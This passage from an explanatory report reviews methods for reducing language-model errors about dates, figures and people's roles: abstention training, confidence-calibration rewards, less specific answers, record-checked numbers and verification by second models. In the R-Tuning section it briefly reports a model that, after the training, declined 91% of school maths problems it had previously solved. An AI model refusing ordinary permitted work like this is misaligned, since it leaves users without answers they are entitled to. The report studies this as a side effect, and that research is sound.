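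Supplying documents doesn't always reduce the number of false answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave two small models retrieved documents for four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B's average share of correct answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it abstained less often. Qwen2.5 7B's share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. When the retrieved documents aren't useful, a model still has to recognise this and abstain.

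### Training a model to abstain

The simplest way to discourage guessing is to fine-tune a model only on facts it already knows. This avoids the damage Gekhman and colleagues found, but it can make a model much less informative. In the test by Becker and colleagues, which also added refusals, biographies lost half their supported claims along with most of the unsupported ones.

R-Tuning keeps unfamiliar questions in the training data but changes their answers to "I don't know". In their version, Wei, Yang and colleagues asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the answer if every attempt was wrong. When Qwen2.5 7B was tested without documents, this cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but also cut its correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. R-Tuning can also make a model decline unrelated tasks. After the training, one model declined 91% of a set of school mathematics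 problems, although it had solved 83% of them before.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, with a simple reward:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

The training method compares several replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model gives three wrong birth years for Harrowgate and one "I don't know". A two-way reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, scores all four replies −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. TruthRL's reward scores the wrong answers −1 and the abstention 0. The average is −0.75, so training makes abstention more likely. If the other three replies had been correct, the average would have been 0.75 and training would have made abstention less likely.

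TruthRL's reward therefore favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the same 50% threshold as in a benchmark that deducts one point for a wrong answer.

The researchers trained copies of each model with each of the two rewards. This is close to a controlled comparison, which isn't possible with finished models such as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's averages on the four sets of questions.

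| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No documents, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Documents, original | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training on correctness alone eliminated abstention. TruthRL produced about eight fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than this training when the model had documents, and about six fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones when it did not. Correct answers fell proportionally more on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Without documents, they fell by half, from 16.4% to 8.2%.

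Developers can also make a model more cautious by rewarding abstention, but the model soon loses more correct answers for each wrong one it avoids. On one set of questions, raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also removed 6.1 correct ones.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a model can give it with a confidence score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The reward is

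reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, used here as a penalty.

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the model gets its highest expected reward, *p*², by stating exactly *p*. This reward grows with *p*, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

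Some other scoring rules lack this second property. Suppose the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could do better by saying, with 0% confidence, that Harrowgate was born in the year 3000, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some prompts. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points after RLCR and 37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other datasets, including SimpleQA, the gap was 21 points after RLCR and 46 after training on correctness alone, so RLCR helped with unfamiliar kinds of question but left the model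 poorly calibrated on them. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

RLCR leaves both correct and wrong answers visible, so the user still sees an invented birth year, perhaps with "20%" beside it. Software could hide answers with confidence scores below a threshold. But on the questions used for training, the score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 69% of the time, so any threshold that hid most of the errors would also hide many correct answers.

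### Answering less precisely

A model may know roughly when something happened but not the exact date. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked when Mark Bils was born. Its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958. "I don't know" would have left out the correct year, and any of the full dates ChatGPT gave would have misled the user.

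Their method, DRAG, samples several replies and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For Bils this would be "1958". They tested it on 12,452 questions about people, places and organisations, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. About half of the replies from a version of Google's PaLM 2 were wrong with ordinary answering, compared with a little over a third with DRAG. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced wrong answers by about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for DRAG. With DRAG, correct but less specific answers rose from about 5% to 20%, and the most specific correct answers fell from roughly 45% to 37%.

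### How to grade "the early 1960s"

Suppose Harrowgate's great-granddaughter Ruth was born on 2 May 1961. A model that says "the early 1960s" is right. If it says "14 March 1961", it has the right year but has invented the day and month. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, propose a score that separates these cases. A correct answer earns

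score = ln(1,000 ÷ width) ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ (1/365))

where the width is the length in years of the period named. They treat "early 1960s" as a third of a decade, or 3.33 years, which gives ln 300 ÷ ln 365,000, or 0.445.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 May 1961 | 1 |
| 1961 | 0.539 |
| The early 1960s | 0.445 |
| The 1960s | 0.360 |
| I don't know | 0 |
| 14 March 1961 | −1 |

This seems a sensible way to grade them. "The early 1960s" deserves partial credit because it is true and narrows the date. "14 March 1961" should count as wrong because a reader will assume the model knows the day. If Ruth had been born on 14 March, the guess would earn full marks, and a grader who saw only one reply could not tell it was a guess.

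Graders that expect one level of detail can misjudge both vaguer and more precise answers. Under Haas and colleagues' rules, "the early 1960s" would probably count as not attempted, as vague figures do. If the question asked only for the year, "14 March 1961" would be marked correct even if the model had invented the day and month, because their grader ignores extra details that the answer key doesn't contradict.

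The score also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If the model is certain about the early 1960s, giving an exact date raises its expected score only if the date is more than 72% likely to be right. For the year alone, the threshold is 94%, because "1961" earns only slightly more than "the early 1960s". These thresholds depend on the penalty and on the 1,000-year starting range. A genealogist might value the exact year much more highly.

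### Training models to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh also trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each question about the birth or death of a prominent person, then found the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared. This became the training answer, even if it was false. If the answers had too little in common, the training answer was "I don't know". The table gives results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column gives the results when a program shortens the original model's answers to one fixed level of detail, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

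| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | Score with fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

Accuracy here includes correct but less specific answers. Training improved all four models, but for Gemma, the largest, a program that cut every date down to the year did better. It raised accuracy from 50% to 83%, which means many of Gemma's wrong dates had the right year, as in the tests by Wallat and colleagues. The comparison slightly favours the program, because the researchers chose to cut dates to the year after seeing the test results. A prompt that asked for a broader answer when in doubt helped Gemma about half as much as training did, and helped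 the other three models much less than training did.

Much of the gain comes from avoiding errors. Without the 1-point penalty for a wrong date, Qwen's score falls slightly after training, from 59.0 to 57.0, so whether the training is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong date does.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) break longer answers into short claims and have the model rate its confidence in each. The model then writes a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, so "born on 9 March 1874" might become "born in 1874" or "born in the 1870s". Their program picks the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold, and the model puts the text back together.

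One study measured the error rate of texts at decreasing levels of detail and averaged the results. On biographies by five models, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones reduced this average by about 21% compared with deleting them. On questions about other subjects, the reduction was 13%. Human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer responses to the originals. The method adds several steps to each answer, which take about as long as having a model reason for longer.

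None of these three trials gives separate results for figures. A less precise answer could be "about £12,000" or "a five-figure sum", but a wrong first digit would make both wrong.

Describing a person's role less precisely often leaves almost no information in the answer. For the question of who wrote the play *The Adding Machine*, the dataset by Yona and colleagues lists the answers "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". Anyone could guess the last from the question. Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers with stock answers such as "was written by an author", under a rule that ranks any correct answer above an abstention or an error. The stock answers won more comparisons than they lost against every model, both before and after training. Against the trained Ministral model, they won 64% and lost 34%.

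Training had mixed effects on questions about authors, owners, spouses and record labels. Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the original model still did better in the comparison, mainly because the trained one often gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained.

Describing a person's role vaguely can also do harm. "Connected with a bribery case" is true of Brian Hood, who exposed the bribery, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he was guilty. A model can always safely replace a date with a longer period that includes it, but there is no similarly harmless category that covers both the whistleblower and the culprit.

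### Matching a figure to a record

A program can check a figure much more strictly if the correct value is in a database. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a way to do this that doesn't rely on the model to judge its own output. It works in four steps:

1. The software retrieves records from a database. Each has an identifier, a description of what it measures, the person or place concerned, a time, a value and a unit.
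2. The model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number.
3. A separate program compares each number with its record under a stated rule.
4. The interface marks matching numbers as verified. It flags numbers that fail the comparison and leaves those without an identifier unmarked.

For example, a record might say that Harrowgate gave the infirmary £12,000 in 1905. Under the strictest rule, only £12,000 passes. Other rules accept rounding or equivalent forms such as "£12K". A tolerance rule accepts a number *v* if it is close enough to the recorded value *v*\* and has a qualifier such as "about":

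|*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*\*|)

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a relative one. With ρ at 1% and no fixed margin, "about £11,900" passes because it is £100 off and the limit is £120, but "£11,900" without "about" fails.

The choice of rule can determine whether a figure passes the check. Solatorio gives an example of a harmful error in which a model says the Philippine economy grew 6% in 2024, when the official figure was 5.7%. Under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers, that 6% would count as verified.

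Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the rule, and that a model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" in its text. Marked numbers therefore can't be miscopied. A correct number stays unmarked if the model doesn't attach an identifier to it, so the number of marks depends on how reliably the model attaches them.

The mark covers only the number. If the model writes "In 1906 Harrowgate gave £12,000" and attaches the 1905 record, the number still passes because the rules compare the value but not the year. "The infirmary gave Harrowgate £12,000" would also pass, although it reverses the roles. A reader could discover either mistake only by opening the record's details. The record might also be wrong, out of date or about a different Harrowgate. Solatorio warns that users may think the mark guarantees more than the number.

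### Verification questions and second models

Most facts have no database record, so other methods use a language model to check them. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions about its claims, answers them and then revises the draft. For a biography of Harrowgate, the questions might include "When was Edwin Harrowgate born?" and "Who was treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary in 1905?" Answering these separately may expose a guess if an answer differs from the draft. It won't help if the model has stored the wrong year and gives it both times.

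Goren and colleagues compared verification questions with their own method of making doubtful claims vaguer. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims averaged 16 percentage points higher with verification questions on biographies and 21 points higher on other subjects. The gap on biographies ranged from under 1 point for gpt-oss-120b to 25 for a Qwen model. The comparison did not measure how much verification questions improved the original drafts.

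Simply asking a model to revise its answer also did worse than their method, by 11 points on biographies. A second round of revision widened the gap to 20 points, so repeated checking by the same model is not necessarily better.

A second model can avoid some of the first one's mistakes, especially if it can search. Most measurements of this come from models that researchers use as graders. OpenAI's web-connected grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader had usually found errors that the reviewers missed. The Wikipedia-based checker used by Goren and colleagues had a precision of 92% and a recall of 91% on 500 human-labelled claims.

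When few details are false, even a good reviewer can flag more true details than false ones, as can the token-level probes of Obeso and colleagues. Such probes could reduce the amount of reviewing by selecting which details to check, but the reviewer would then not see a false role that the probe missed.

### Dates, figures and roles compared

| Remedy | Dates | Figures | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
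| Search | Nearly solves short questions about fixed dates | Nearly solves fixed figures, but the EBU's audit found many problems with a changing death toll | Works for many questions that ask for a name, but chatbots with search have named former office-holders |
| Training to abstain | Fewer wrong answers overall, no separate result | Same | Same |
| Calibrated confidence | Better calibration overall, no separate result | Same | Same |
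| Less precise answers | Improved accuracy on birth and death dates in four models | No separate result | More right answers, but many say little |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | Leaves the year in the sentence unchecked | Proof that a marked figure matches a record | Leaves unchecked who did what |
| Verification questions | Measured only on whole answers | Same | Same |
| Second-model review | Measured on mixed claims | Same | Same |

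The evidence is weakest for roles. Biographies contain many of them, but OpenAI and Goren et al. both count every claim equally, so naming the wrong supervisor matters as much as inventing a criminal conviction. The questions about authors, owners and spouses come closest to testing roles separately, but they ask who filled a role, not which role a person had. None of these trials measures how often a remedy stops a model from describing a witness, reporter or victim as the accused. A remedy could improve the average result by correcting most birth dates without reducing those errors.
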